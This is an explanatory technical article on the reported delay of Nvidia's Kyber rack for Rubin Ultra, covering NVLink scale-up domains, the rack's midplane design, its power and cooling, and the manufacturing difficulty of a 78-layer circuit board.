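# The reported delay of Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra, and Nvidia's denial

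## What are Rubin Ultra, Kyber and a rack-scale system?

Kyber is a cabinet that Nvidia designed to hold 144 of its Rubin Ultra chips, which it scheduled for 2027. The American company's processors run most of the world's AI. On 5 July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in a thread on X that Kyber would slip by more than a year, to 2028, because a large circuit board inside it was too hard to manufacture. Nvidia replied the next day, "Our roadmap is intact." Tom's Hardware reported both the claims and the reply in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). In mid-July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, the generation before Rubin Ultra. Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Huang had not addressed the Kyber reports.

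SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and data centres to cloud companies, chipmakers and AI laboratories, and publishes some of it in a newsletter.

### From a die to a rack

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once, which suits it to training and running AI models. The calculations happen on a die, a single piece of silicon. Chip factories can print only a limited area of silicon in one exposure, and the largest AI dies already fill that area. Nvidia gets past this limit by putting several dies side by side in one package, along with fast memory. Nvidia now uses "GPU" to mean the whole package. The Rubin GPU of 2026 has two dies per package, like the Blackwell GPU before it. Rubin Ultra had four when Nvidia announced it in March 2025.

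A single GPU package doesn't have enough memory to hold a large model. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Nvidia. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 336 gigabytes, while a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. Software therefore splits the model across several GPUs, which must repeatedly exchange intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. If the links between them are slow, expensive processors sit idle.

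NVLink is Nvidia's fastest link for this traffic. Each GPU connects to a set of NVLink switches, which are chips that route data between GPUs. The GPUs that can all reach one another this way form a scale-up domain, which software can treat almost as one very large accelerator. Data bound for a GPU outside the domain leaves through a network card and travels over the scale-out network, which is slower but can span a whole data centre. Nvidia's product page for the current rack lists NVLink for scale-up, and InfiniBand and Ethernet, two kinds of data-centre network, for scale-out.

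So far a scale-up domain has usually fit within one cabinet because copper links have a short reach. Huang put it at "a meter or two" in his March 2025 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. Optical fibre goes much farther, but it needs plug-in devices to turn the electrical signal into light and back, and Huang said each one uses 30 watts and costs about $1,000. In a cluster of 250,000 GPUs he counted six of them per GPU, or 180 watts and $6,000 for every GPU. Those figures were for the scale-out network, and Huang was using them to sell a cheaper optical switch, but they show why Nvidia keeps to copper inside the domain for as long as it can. To enlarge a copper domain, engineers have to pack more GPUs into the same couple of metres.

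That packing produces a rack-scale system, a cabinet of GPUs, ordinary processors (CPUs) and switches that a company designs and sells as one computer. Nvidia shipped its first, the GB200 NVL72, in 2024. Its 2026 successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in 18 compute trays, with nine trays of NVLink switches. Nvidia's technical blog post *NVIDIA Vera Rubin POD* (2026) gives the NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU and 260 terabytes per second for the rack, over some 5,000 copper cables at the back. The rack weighs about as much as a pickup truck. Nvidia calls this rack design Oberon. Its successor, Kyber, doubles the number of GPUs to 144 and replaces the cables between the compute and switch trays with rigid circuit boards called midplanes.

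### When a larger domain helps

The usual argument for a bigger domain concerns mixture-of-experts models, which included nearly all the leading models by 2026. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts. The experts sit on different GPUs, so a token on one GPU may need experts on several others. The SemiAnalysis newsletter *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie, Nishball and colleagues, 2026) describes how each GPU first sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts ("dispatch"). The results then return to the GPUs the tokens came from ("combine"), and the next layer begins. Every GPU may need to send data to every other GPU at each layer. The cloud company Nebius (2026) writes in *Inside the Nebius + PyTorch DeepSeek V3 recipe* that this communication quickly takes up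 most of the running time in training.

Nvidia says its 72-GPU domain delivers up to ten times the performance per watt of the previous generation on certain mixture-of-experts models, TechInformed reports. The chip changed between generations along with the size of the domain, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from domain size.

*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) reports a cleaner test, which used a single NVL72 rack and changed only how many of its GPUs shared the experts of a model called DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Increasing the number of GPUs from eight to 64 reduced the experts on each from 48 to six. When every GPU had 128 tokens to process at a time, this cut the time for one mixture-of-experts layer from 182 microseconds to 103.

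The gain comes from reading fewer parameters from memory. A GPU has to read an expert's parameters from its own memory before applying that expert, and with 128 tokens per GPU, nearly every expert is used. A GPU in the group of eight therefore reads close to 48 experts, while a GPU in the group of 64 reads at most six, although each handles the same number of token-and-expert pairings. The extra distance added very little time. The round trip of dispatch and combine, which the paper timed at one token per GPU, stayed between 16.6 and 17.8 microseconds as the group grew. Competing software, MegaMoE, gained even more from the larger group at these medium batch sizes, so the effect is not limited to one program.

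The same paper shows that the gain disappears when each GPU has very few tokens or very many. If each GPU has one token and each token needs *k* experts, *N* GPUs share *N* × *k* requests, so each reads about *k* experts whether *N* is eight or 64. With thousands of tokens per GPU, calculation takes longer than reading memory, and a larger group doesn't reduce the calculation. If each GPU brings *T* tokens, it has to process *T* × *k* pairings of token and expert at any group size.

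Huang's charts from March 2025 showed the same pattern. In Nvidia's simulations of a Blackwell system, total output was highest with the experts spread over only eight GPUs. Replies to a single user were fastest with the experts spread over four GPUs and each calculation split among 16. Between these extremes, where Huang expected operators to run their machines, it was best to spread the experts over 64 GPUs.

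Neither source measured how much a domain of 144 GPUs would add to one of 72. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, simple division suggests not very much. Going from eight GPUs to 64 reduced the number of experts each GPU stores by 42, and going from 64 to 128 would reduce it by only three more. A model with many more experts, or much larger ones, would gain more, and a GPU that stores fewer experts also has memory free for longer conversations. A model can also be spread over 144 GPUs using 72-GPU domains. The Nebius recipe spreads a model across separate servers, with GPUs reading and writing one another's memory over the scale-out network, though this traffic is slower.

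Nvidia also offers an alternative to a bigger domain when a system is too slow. In March 2026 Huang said that a 72-GPU domain "runs out of steam" for services that deliver a thousand tokens per second. For those services, he proposed a rack of a different kind of chip from the start-up Groq, whose technology Nvidia had licensed.

### The roadmap of March 2026

Nvidia set out its plans on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its annual conference. The sequence below comes from Nvidia's transcript of the keynote (2026) and the accompanying technical blog post.

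Vera Rubin comes in Oberon racks of 72 GPUs, due to ship in the second half of 2026. At the end of May, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Ramps Into Full Production* (Nvidia, 2026) narrowed that window to the fall.

Rubin Ultra follows, and Nvidia planned to offer it in three sizes of scale-up domain. The smallest was a single Oberon rack of 72 GPUs, and the next was a Kyber rack of 144. The largest, which the blog post calls the flagship, would use optical links to join eight Oberon racks into a domain of 576 GPUs. A week after the keynote, Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to build the flagship only in small numbers, for testing.

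The GPU after Rubin Ultra is Feynman, which uses Kyber racks. Eight of these racks, again connected by optical links, would form a domain of 1,152 GPUs.

The dates are less firm than the sequence. Of the systems still to come, the blog post gives a date only for Vera Rubin NVL72, and Huang named no years aloud when presenting the roadmap. The date for Rubin Ultra goes back to his March 2025 keynote, where he gave the second half of 2027. In an October 2025 blog post, Nvidia likewise said Kyber would house Rubin Ultra "by 2027". Feynman would follow in 2028 if Nvidia keeps to the yearly schedule that Huang advertised at both events.

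Rubin Ultra does not need Kyber. Huang stressed that Oberon would remain available, so customers could move to the new chip without changing their racks. If Kyber is late, Nvidia can still ship the GPU in 2027, though buyers would have to do without the 144-GPU domain.

### What the labels count

The number in a name like NVL72 is the number of GPUs in the scale-up domain, but Nvidia has twice changed what it counts as a GPU. With Blackwell it counted packages. In March 2025 Huang called that a mistake and announced that from Rubin onwards each die would count as a GPU, so the Vera Rubin rack, with 72 packages of two dies each, became NVL144. In January 2026 Nvidia went back to counting packages, and the same rack became NVL72. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) quotes an Nvidia director, Dion Harris, who said the reversal was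 for consistency with Blackwell.

| Label | In use | Machine | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | from March 2025 | one Oberon rack | 72 packages × 2 dies |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | from January 2026 | the same Oberon rack | 72 packages |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | from March 2025 | one Kyber rack | 144 packages × 4 dies |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | from March 2026 | one Kyber rack | 144 packages |
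| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | from March 2026 | eight Oberon racks | 8 × 72 packages |
| Feynman NVL1152 | from March 2026 | eight Kyber racks | 8 × 144 packages |

Two of these labels have each been used for two different machines. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed an NVL144 for the second half of 2026, referring to the ordinary Vera Rubin rack, not Kyber. In articles from the summer of 2026 that say NVL144 is late, NVL144 refers to Kyber. Nvidia's October 2025 blog post uses both naming systems, because Nvidia later corrected the Vera Rubin label to NVL72 but left in a sentence that describes Kyber as having 576 GPUs.

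Kyber's figure fell from 576 to 144 because the old one counted dies and the new one counts packages, not because the rack shrank. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that the old figure was 144 packages times four dies. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, worked out that the 2025 prototype had 72 compute blades with two packages each. The 2026 version has 36 blades with four packages each, which also makes 144.

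Even the Tom's Hardware report that carried Nvidia's denial makes a similar mistake. It describes the troublesome circuit board as connecting eight Oberon racks, which is the layout of the new NVL576, but the board Huang showed on stage sits inside a single Kyber rack.

Counting packages has a drawback too, because it doesn't show how much silicon each one holds. Tom's Hardware also reported that Nvidia had dropped the four-die Rubin Ultra about a week before the Kyber story, in favour of a version with two dies and half the computing power. A Kyber rack full of the smaller chips would have 288 dies instead of the original design's 576, but would still be called NVL144.

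## How does a Kyber rack connect 144 GPUs?

Kyber's compute blades stand upright at the front of the rack, and its switch blades stand upright at the back. The midplanes sit between them and carry every NVLink signal between the two sides. In his March 2026 keynote, Huang showed the parts and contrasted the blades with Vera Rubin's trays, which slide in horizontally (Nvidia, *Transcript*, 2026). Nvidia had earlier compared the arrangement to books on a shelf.

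Patel and colleagues describe a rack with two canisters, which are frames that hold 18 compute blades each. Each compute blade carries four Rubin Ultra GPUs and two Vera CPUs, for a total of 144 GPUs and 72 CPUs. Twelve switch blades at the back carry six NVLink switches each, for a total of 72 switches. Each canister has its own midplane, so 72 GPUs plug into each midplane.

Nvidia has confirmed that Kyber has upright blades, a midplane with switches behind it, and 144 GPUs in one domain. Most of the finer detail below comes from Patel and colleagues, who described Kyber prototypes built around the ordinary Rubin chip and warned that Nvidia would redo the design for Rubin Ultra. The compute board Huang showed had covers where the GPUs would go, and heise online presumed that no finished chips existed yet. The counts are best read as the design of March 2026, which could still change before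 anything shipped.

### The path of one signal

When a GPU in one canister sends data to a GPU in the other, the data leaves the first GPU as an electrical signal on a differential pair, two copper conductors that carry equal and opposite voltages. Each GPU has its own connector to the midplane. The connector has room for 80 pairs, and NVLink uses 72 of them.

Each GPU has to reach all 12 switch blades, so the midplane routes six of the GPU's 72 pairs to each blade, one for each switch on that blade. The signals cross the midplane to connectors on the other side, where the switch blades plug in.

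From there the signal travels through a flyover cable, a thin copper cable that runs above the switch blade's circuit board. Patel and colleagues say the distance is too long for the copper tracks (traces) inside the board. The switch reads the destination and sends the data out through the port that leads to the second GPU. The signal then takes a similar route in reverse, through another flyover cable, a connector, the second canister's midplane and the second GPU's connector.

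Every switch blade plugs into both midplanes, so the midplanes don't have to be joined to each other. Patel and colleagues expect a production switch blade to have six connectors, three for each midplane. The prototype they photographed had 12 less dense ones. A message between two GPUs passes through a single switch, whether or not they are in the same canister. If they are, the message crosses the same midplane twice.

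The flyover cables are there because a circuit board weakens a fast signal more than a cable does. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis article on the rack before Kyber, describe three causes:

- At high frequencies, current crowds towards the surface of the copper, so any roughness there adds resistance.
- The signal's electric field extends into the board's insulating material, which absorbs some of the energy as heat.
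- Abrupt changes in the path, such as the plated holes that connect one layer of the board to another, reflect part of the signal backwards.

The first two losses grow with frequency. Traces that run too close together also interfere with one another. The drawback of cables in Kyber is that the switches have to sit farther back from the midplane to make room for them. In March 2026, according to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia was telling suppliers to plan for cables attached directly to the switch package, which would reduce the loss further.

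Loss matters more than usual here because each pair carries data in both directions at once. If one end transmits a voltage *a* and the other transmits *b*, the wire carries *a* + *b*. The first end subtracts the *a* it sent, which leaves *b*. Chu and colleagues note that even a slight delay in the subtraction can make the link fail. Loss along the wire also weakens the incoming signal, while the outgoing one is at full strength, so a small error in the subtraction can swamp the incoming data.

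### Why 144 GPUs need 72 switches

Each of a GPU's 72 links carries 200 gigabits per second in each direction:

72 × 200 Gbit/s = 14.4 Tbit/s each way

Each GPU can send and receive 1.8 terabytes per second in each direction, or 3.6 in total, the same as in Oberon, today's Vera Rubin rack. On these figures, Kyber doubles the number of GPUs that can exchange data at full speed but doesn't increase the speed of each GPU's connection.

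Each of the 144 GPUs has 72 links, for a total of 10,368. The 72 NVLink switches each have 144 ports of 200 gigabits per second, which also makes 10,368. Every GPU therefore has exactly one link to every switch.

The number of pairs also matches on both sides of a midplane. On one side, 72 GPUs bring in 72 pairs each, for a total of 72 × 72 = 5,184. On the other, 12 switch blades have three connectors each, with 144 pairs in use per connector, for a total of 12 × 3 × 144 = 5,184.

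Any two GPUs therefore have 72 parallel routes between them, one through each switch. If a GPU has data for only one other, it can spread the data over all 72 routes and send at the full 14.4 terabits per second. If it sends equally to all 143 others, as it roughly does when a mixture-of-experts model dispatches its tokens, each gets about 0.1 terabits per second. These rates are the same wherever the GPUs sit in the rack. A popular expert can still cause a bottleneck, because the GPU that holds it can receive only 14.4 terabits per second in total, however many GPUs send it tokens.

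The same layout limits the effect of a broken part. Removing one switch blade would take away six of each GPU's 72 links, or about 8% of its bandwidth, but every GPU could still reach every other. Nvidia already lets operators of Vera Rubin racks replace switch trays while the rack keeps running.

It is no accident that the domain stops at 144. Suppose a rack has *N* GPUs with *L* links each, and switches with *P* ports. If every port is in use, the number of switches is *N* × *L* / *P*. For each GPU to have a link to every switch, there can't be more switches than it has links:

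*N* × *L* / *P* ≤ *L*, so *N* ≤ *P*

A single layer of 144-port switches wired this way can connect at most 144 GPUs, however many links each GPU has. An Oberon rack has 72 GPUs, half that limit, so each GPU has two links to each of the 36 switches. Kyber reaches the limit with 144 GPUs. A larger system, such as the 576-GPU one, needs switches with more ports, a second layer of switches or some sharing of links.

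Patel and colleagues doubted their own switch figure. All their evidence from suppliers pointed to a new switch with the same bandwidth as the old one, but they found this illogical and believed Nvidia would double both the bandwidth and the number of ports. With 288 ports per switch, the rack would need only 36 switches. The GPUs would still have the same number of links, so the midplanes would still have to carry all 10,368.

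### From cables to a board

Vera Rubin NVL72, which uses the Oberon rack, has 72 GPUs with 72 differential pairs each, or 5,184 pairs in all. That fits Nvidia's figure of about 5,000 copper cables, so a "cable" in Nvidia's count is one differential pair. The cables come preassembled in four cartridges and total more than two miles in length.

The Blackwell version of Oberon had the same number of cables and half the bandwidth. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the bandwidth by sending signals both ways on each pair. With the older one-way signalling, the rack would have needed ten thousand cables, and five thousand had already caused reliability problems at scale. A rack of 144 GPUs would need ten thousand even with two-way signalling. Huang said in the keynote that Nvidia also chose a midplane because cables can carry the signal only a limited distance.

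Nvidia had also tried to avoid the crowding by using optics. Ian Buck, who runs its data centre business, told the trade publication DCD in March 2025 about an earlier system called Ranger, which connected GPUs over optical fibre and was as big as a keynote stage. The optical connections used half its power, and Ranger never reached production. Nvidia then focused on fitting as many GPUs as it could within the short range of copper connections.

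Kyber's midplane has no cables, but other parts of the rack do, although reports often describe the whole rack as cable-free. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVLink signals travel through circuit board inside the switch trays and through cables between the trays. In Kyber, the signals travel through a circuit board between the compute and switch blades, and the cables are inside the switch blades. The 72 switches in the March 2026 design need 10,368 pairs of flyover cable. These cables are short, and workers can fit them before the blade goes into the rack. But the signals have to cross a large circuit board, with the losses that Chu and colleagues describe, and Nvidia has to find suppliers who can make that board.

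The number of midplanes has already changed once. The March 2025 prototype had four canisters instead of two. *Tom's Hardware's Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* describes the blades on display as either prototypes or mockups, with three switches on each switch blade. By March 2026, the switch blades were twice as tall and held six switches each.

| | Oberon (Vera Rubin) | Kyber, March 2025 | Kyber, March 2026 |
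|---|---|---|---|
| GPU packages | 72 | 144 | 144 |
| Compute units | 18 horizontal trays | 72 upright blades in 4 canisters | 36 upright blades in 2 canisters |
| GPUs per unit | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Switches per tray or blade | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Between compute and switches | about 5,000 cables | 4 midplanes | 2 midplanes |

ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge* shows one of the 2025 boards. It had 72 connectors, arranged in four rows and 18 columns, with one column per blade. The canister it served held 36 GPUs. The 2026 canister holds 72 GPUs and would also need 72 connectors if each GPU used one. The change halved the number of boards, so each now serves twice as many GPUs.

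### Would a cabled Kyber need 20,000 cables?

When the delay was reported in July 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that a cabled version of the same rack would need "upward of 20,000 discrete cables". The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn also put the number above 20,000 and added that the cables would make the rack at least 30% heavier. Its article, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* by 龙, credited both figures to an unnamed technical analysis. Neither article shows a calculation.

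Calculating from the number of links gives about half as many cables. A cabled Kyber rack needs 10,368 if each cable is one pair, as in Nvidia's count for Oberon, and each pair carries signals both ways, as in the March 2026 design.

Patel and colleagues describe a concept, which Nvidia had not announced, that would join two Kyber racks into a domain of 288 GPUs. At 72 pairs per GPU, this would take up to 288 × 72 = 20,736 additional pairs of cable. A reader who mistook this figure for NVL144's would arrive at the number reported in the press.

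Two other calculations also give 20,736. With one-way signalling, every link needs two pairs, one for each direction, so 144 GPUs would need 144 × 144 = 20,736 pairs. Counting the two conductors in each of 10,368 pairs separately gives the same total. All three calculations double 10,368, so readers can't tell from the total alone which of them, if any, the unnamed analysis used.

The smaller figure, 10,368, is still twice Oberon's 5,184, and Oberon's cables were already hard to keep reliable, so the case for a midplane doesn't depend on the 20,000 figure. But 10,368 is the better number for comparing the two racks, because 20,000 makes the increase look fourfold.

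### Cooling

Charlie Boyle, who heads Nvidia's DGX systems, told DCD in 2025 that Kyber would have "100 percent liquid cooling, no fans". Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat out of the rack. Vera Rubin's compute trays are already fully liquid-cooled, while Blackwell's still have some fans.

Liquid cooling also lets Nvidia cover Kyber's midplane with connectors. In an air-cooled system, a solid midplane would block air flowing from front to back. ServeTheHome points out that midplanes in ordinary blade servers usually have openings for airflow, which take up space that connectors could use.

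Nvidia designs all the racks in its MGX family, including Kyber, to accept cooling water at 45°C, so in many climates outside air can do most of the cooling. But warmer water can absorb less heat per litre before it gets too hot. Chu and colleagues believe that Vera Rubin's coolant can leave the rack at up to 65°C. If the same limit applied to a Kyber rack drawing 600 kilowatts, the water could warm by 20 degrees, and the rack would need about seven litres per second.

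### Power

Nvidia gave the 600-kilowatt figure in March 2025 for a Kyber rack with 144 four-die packages, when Blackwell racks drew about 120 kilowatts. It didn't repeat the figure when it showed the new layout a year later. A rack of two-die chips should need less power. Chu and colleagues put a Vera Rubin rack, which has 72 two-die GPUs, at 180 to 220 kilowatts. Doubling that gives a rough estimate of 360 to 440 kilowatts for 144 GPUs, but Rubin Ultra is a different chip and may draw a different amount of power.

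Either amount is too much for how racks distribute power now. In an Oberon rack, power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and a thick copper bar called a busbar carries it to the trays. Current is power divided by voltage, so 220 kilowatts at 50 volts means 4,400 amps. The busbar in Vera Rubin is rated for a little over 5,000 amps and already needs liquid cooling. At 400 kilowatts the current would be 8,000 amps, and at 600 kilowatts it would be 12,000.

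Nvidia's design supplies the rack with direct current at 800 volts. At that voltage, 600 kilowatts takes only 750 amps. Raising the voltage from 50 to 800 cuts the current needed for the same power by a factor of 16. Because the heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, the loss in the same piece of copper falls by a factor of 256.

Space is the other problem. In a May 2025 post, Nvidia calculated that a one-megawatt Kyber rack on the old system would need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar, and that its power shelves could fill 64 rack units (each 4.4 centimetres high), leaving no room for the computers. The company plans to convert the grid's alternating current once, at the edge of the data centre, and send 800 volts straight to the racks. According to Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*, from October 2025, a converter beside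 the GPU in each compute node then steps the voltage down 64 to 1, to about 12 volts.

The 2025 prototype came with a second cabinet, called a sidecar, for power and cooling equipment. DCD calculated that one Kyber rack therefore took up the floor space of two, while a Blackwell rack took up "one and a bit" because several racks could share the equipment. Two Oberon racks also hold 144 GPUs, so the Kyber prototype saved little floor space per GPU package. The four-die chips would have put more computing power in the same area, but the denser rack's main benefit to a buyer is a single domain of 144 GPUs.

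Large racks are also difficult for the grid to supply because GPUs training a model tend to calculate together and then wait for data together. Nvidia says a rack's power draw can jump between about 30% and 100% of its maximum within milliseconds, which is a swing of 420 kilowatts for a 600-kilowatt rack. Nvidia's design uses capacitors near the racks to absorb the fastest changes and large batteries where the site connects to the grid for slower ones.

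In May 2025 Nvidia expected full-scale production of 800-volt data centres to coincide with Kyber in 2027, but 800-volt power can also be used without Kyber. Chu and colleagues describe how a customer could put an 800-volt power cabinet next to a Vera Rubin rack, which would need its own converters to bring the voltage down to 50. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia had demonstrated 800-volt power at a lab near its headquarters. On its product page for the system, Nvidia describes 800 volts as an "evolutionary path" that data centres can adopt in steps. An operator that has already built for 800 volts could therefore use the supply for Oberon racks while it waits for Kyber, though it would lose some of the space and efficiency gains expected from the higher voltage.

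## Why is Kyber's midplane hard to manufacture?

Nvidia hasn't published a specification for Kyber's midplane. Most reports repeat figures from unnamed trade analyses, which Tom's Hardware summarised in July 2026. These describe a board of close to a square metre with 78 copper layers, made by pressing together three 26-layer sections. The gaps between its traces are 25 micrometres or less, about a third of the width of a human hair. Its impedance, which governs how much of a signal reflects, may vary by no more than 5%. 龙, writing for Wallstreetcn, adds that the board uses M9, a recent grade of low-loss laminate, with quartz cloth and PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon.

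The board needs many layers because traces can't cross on the same layer, and each midplane has to carry 5,184 pairs. If half of the 78 layers carry signals and the other half are sheets of grounded copper that shield them, each signal layer has to fit about 133 pairs.

SemiAnalysis said that the board "remains challenging" to manufacture, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. That description doesn't identify which step was failing. Other companies have made boards with more than 78 layers, but Kyber's midplane combines a high layer count with a large area and very fast signals, and each of these makes the others harder to achieve.

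### How factories make a multilayer board

**Etching.** The raw material is copper-clad laminate, a thin sheet of resin, usually reinforced with woven glass, with copper foil on its faces. The factory prints a protective film on the copper in the pattern of the traces, then dissolves the exposed copper with a chemical. The chemical also dissolves some copper sideways under the film, so the traces come out slightly too narrow. An error of 2.5 micrometres narrows a 50-micrometre trace (the usual width, according to gmt8press) by 5%, but a 25-micrometre trace by 10%. Factories can avoid some of this narrowing by depositing copper only where they want it. 陈 and 解 (2025) write in *AI 驱动 PCB 全面升级*, a report for the broker Soochow Securities, that such processes are pushing widths below 10 micrometres. With either method, one break or short circuit can ruin a layer, and a larger sheet has more places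 for one to occur.

During lamination, workers stack the finished sheets with half-cured resin between them, and a hot press fuses the stack. The sheets stretch or shrink slightly in the process, by different amounts. If one layer shrinks by 0.01% more than its neighbours, a copper pad half a metre from the centre ends up 50 micrometres out of place, twice the width of a 25-micrometre trace. The error is proportional to the board's length, so it would be a third as large on a board a third as long.

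Heat can also warp the board. The laminate gmt8press describes expands by seven millionths of its length per degree Celsius, and copper by about 17 millionths. If the press heats them by 180°C, a metre of laminate on its own would grow by 1.3 millimetres and a metre of copper by 3.1 millimetres. In the board they are bonded together, so the difference causes stress. If one half of the stack has more copper than the other, the board bends as it cools, and its connectors may no longer line up with those on the blades.

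Drilled and plated holes, called vias, connect the layers to one another and to the connectors. To Lockwood, the 72 connectors on the 2025 prototype appeared to have 152 pins each, or nearly 11,000 in all. In the March 2026 design, both conductors of every signal pair enter on one side of the midplane and leave on the other. If each contact has its own hole, the board needs more than 20,000 holes for signals, plus more for grounding.

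The holes are also deep. Very thick boards from the Japanese manufacturer OKI have one layer for every 60 to 80 micrometres of thickness. At that spacing, a 78-layer board would be about 5 to 6.5 millimetres thick, and a hole 0.2 millimetres wide would be at least 25 times as deep as it is wide. A drill bit that thin bends easily, can miss its pad on the far side, and wears out quickly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China’s AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs underneath*, reports that drill bits are lasting a tenth as long as usual now that boards for systems like Rubin Ultra are approaching 78 layers and using denser laminates.

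The factory plates each hole with copper in a chemical bath. Fresh liquid doesn't easily reach the middle of a deep, narrow hole, so the copper there tends to be thinner than at the ends. A thin spot may pass its first test and then crack after the board has heated and cooled many times.

**Back-drilling.** A hole through the whole board usually extends past the layer where its signal leaves. The unused length, called a stub, is a dead end that reflects part of the signal. When the stub is a quarter of a wavelength long, the reflection has travelled half a wavelength by the time it gets back, so it arrives upside down and cancels the signal. For a stub of length *L* in a material with dielectric constant *Dk*, this first happens at the frequency

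*f* = *c* / (4 × *L* × √*Dk*)

where *c* is the speed of light. With a *Dk* of 3, a five-millimetre stub cancels signals at about 9 gigahertz, and one of 0.77 millimetres does so at 56 gigahertz, a frequency that matters for Kyber's links. The factory therefore drills back into the hole from the far side with a slightly wider bit to remove the unused copper. If the bit stops too early, it leaves a stub. If it goes too far, it cuts the connection, and at 60 to 80 micrometres per layer, a depth error of 0.2 millimetres is two or three layers.

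Machines then test the board for breaks and short circuits, and technicians measure its impedance. A fault inside the finished stack is very hard to repair, so one bad layer can mean scrapping the whole 78-layer board.

Pressing the board from three sections eases some of these problems. The factory can drill and plate each 26-layer section separately, so the holes are a third as deep and the stubs are shorter. But it still has to align the sections, press them together without warping them and make any connections between them.

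### How fast are the signals?

According to the trade analyses, the board must carry "448 Gb/s-class" signals, but Patel and colleagues describe links of 200 gigabits per second in each direction. The two figures are compatible if 448 counts both directions. A link usually sends extra bits for error correction, so one that delivers 200 gigabits of data per second runs at about 224, and twice that is 448. Patel and colleagues also write, of the later Feynman generation, that Nvidia has been unable to move from 224 gigabits in both directions to 448 in one, so the earlier Kyber design is unlikely to rely on 448 in one direction.

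Other sources give lower figures too. 陈 and 解 wrote in September 2025 that the backplane was for 224-gigabit links. A broker's note from June 2026 gives "337G and above" without explanation.

The distinction matters because loss depends on frequency, and traffic in the opposite direction doesn't raise the frequency. Links at this speed commonly use PAM4, which sends two bits per symbol using four voltage levels, so 224 gigabits per second takes 112 billion symbols per second. The fastest pattern alternates between two symbols, so it repeats at half that rate, or 56 gigahertz, the figure I-Connect007 Magazine gives for such links. A one-way 448-gigabit signal using PAM4 would need 112 gigahertz. The board therefore probably carries lower frequencies than "448 Gb/s-class" suggests.

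### Why the laminate matters

Insertion loss is the power a signal loses through a connection, measured in decibels (dB). A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power, and 20 dB leaves a hundredth. PCBSync, which sells circuit boards, gives the example of a laminate that loses 1.5 dB per inch. An eight-inch trace on it would lose 12 dB, leaving almost no allowance for vias, connectors and variations in manufacturing.

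The part of the loss that occurs in the insulation depends on the dielectric constant *Dk*, which also sets the signal's speed, and on the dissipation factor *Df*, which measures how much energy the material absorbs. With the frequency *f* in gigahertz,

loss in dB per metre ≈ 91 × *f* × √*Dk* × *Df*

I-Connect007 Magazine recommends a *Df* of 0.002 and a *Dk* of 3.2 to 3.4 for 224-gigabit signals. At 56 gigahertz, a signal loses about 9 dB over half a metre of such material. SEMIVISION, a newsletter on the chip industry, gives a *Df* of 0.0007 and a *Dk* of about 3.0 for M9 with quartz cloth, which would reduce the loss to about 3 dB. A small server board can use the first material because its traces are short, but some traces on a board approaching a square metre probably run for tens of centimetres.

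The copper also weakens the signal. At 56 gigahertz, current flows only in the outer 0.3 micrometres or so of a trace. 陈 and 解 say that 224-gigabit boards need foil with a roughness of 0.4 micrometres or less, so even very smooth foil has bumps about as large as the depth of the current. Manufacturers traditionally roughened foil so that the resin would grip it. With smoother foil, less signal is lost, but manufacturers need another way to keep the layers from separating.

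Narrow traces lose more of the signal because they have less surface. By a rough estimate, a perfectly smooth trace 25 micrometres wide and 15 thick would lose about 34 dB over half a metre from resistance alone, leaving less than a thousandth of the power. A trace 100 micrometres wide would lose about 12 dB. The midplane's long traces are therefore probably wider than 25 micrometres, and the reported figure may apply only to short stretches, such as where traces pass between connector pins.

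A signal also reflects wherever the impedance changes. Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current in a travelling signal, and it depends on the width of the trace, the distance to the nearest grounded layer and the *Dk* of the material between them. When a signal passes from impedance *Z*₁ to *Z*₂, the fraction of its voltage that reflects is

(*Z*₂ − *Z*₁) / (*Z*₂ + *Z*₁)

With a 5% tolerance, the worst case is a stretch of wire with impedance 5% too low followed by one 5% too high. The fraction of the voltage reflected is then (1.05 − 0.95) / (1.05 + 0.95), or 5%. That would be a small problem on a one-way link, but on Kyber's two-way links the reflection returns to a chip that is receiving data on the same wire. If the incoming signal has lost 20 dB, it has a tenth of its original voltage, and a 5% echo of the outgoing signal is half as strong as the data. The chip has to cancel these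 echoes too.

The reinforcing cloth can also make the signals in a pair of conductors travel at different speeds. This happens if one conductor runs over a bundle of glass fibres and the other over resin, which has a different *Dk*. Over half a metre, a *Dk* of 3.05 instead of 3.00 delays a signal by about 24 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). At 112 billion symbols per second, each symbol lasts about 9 picoseconds, so the two halves of the signal would arrive more than two symbols apart. Spreading the fibres evenly reduces the effect.

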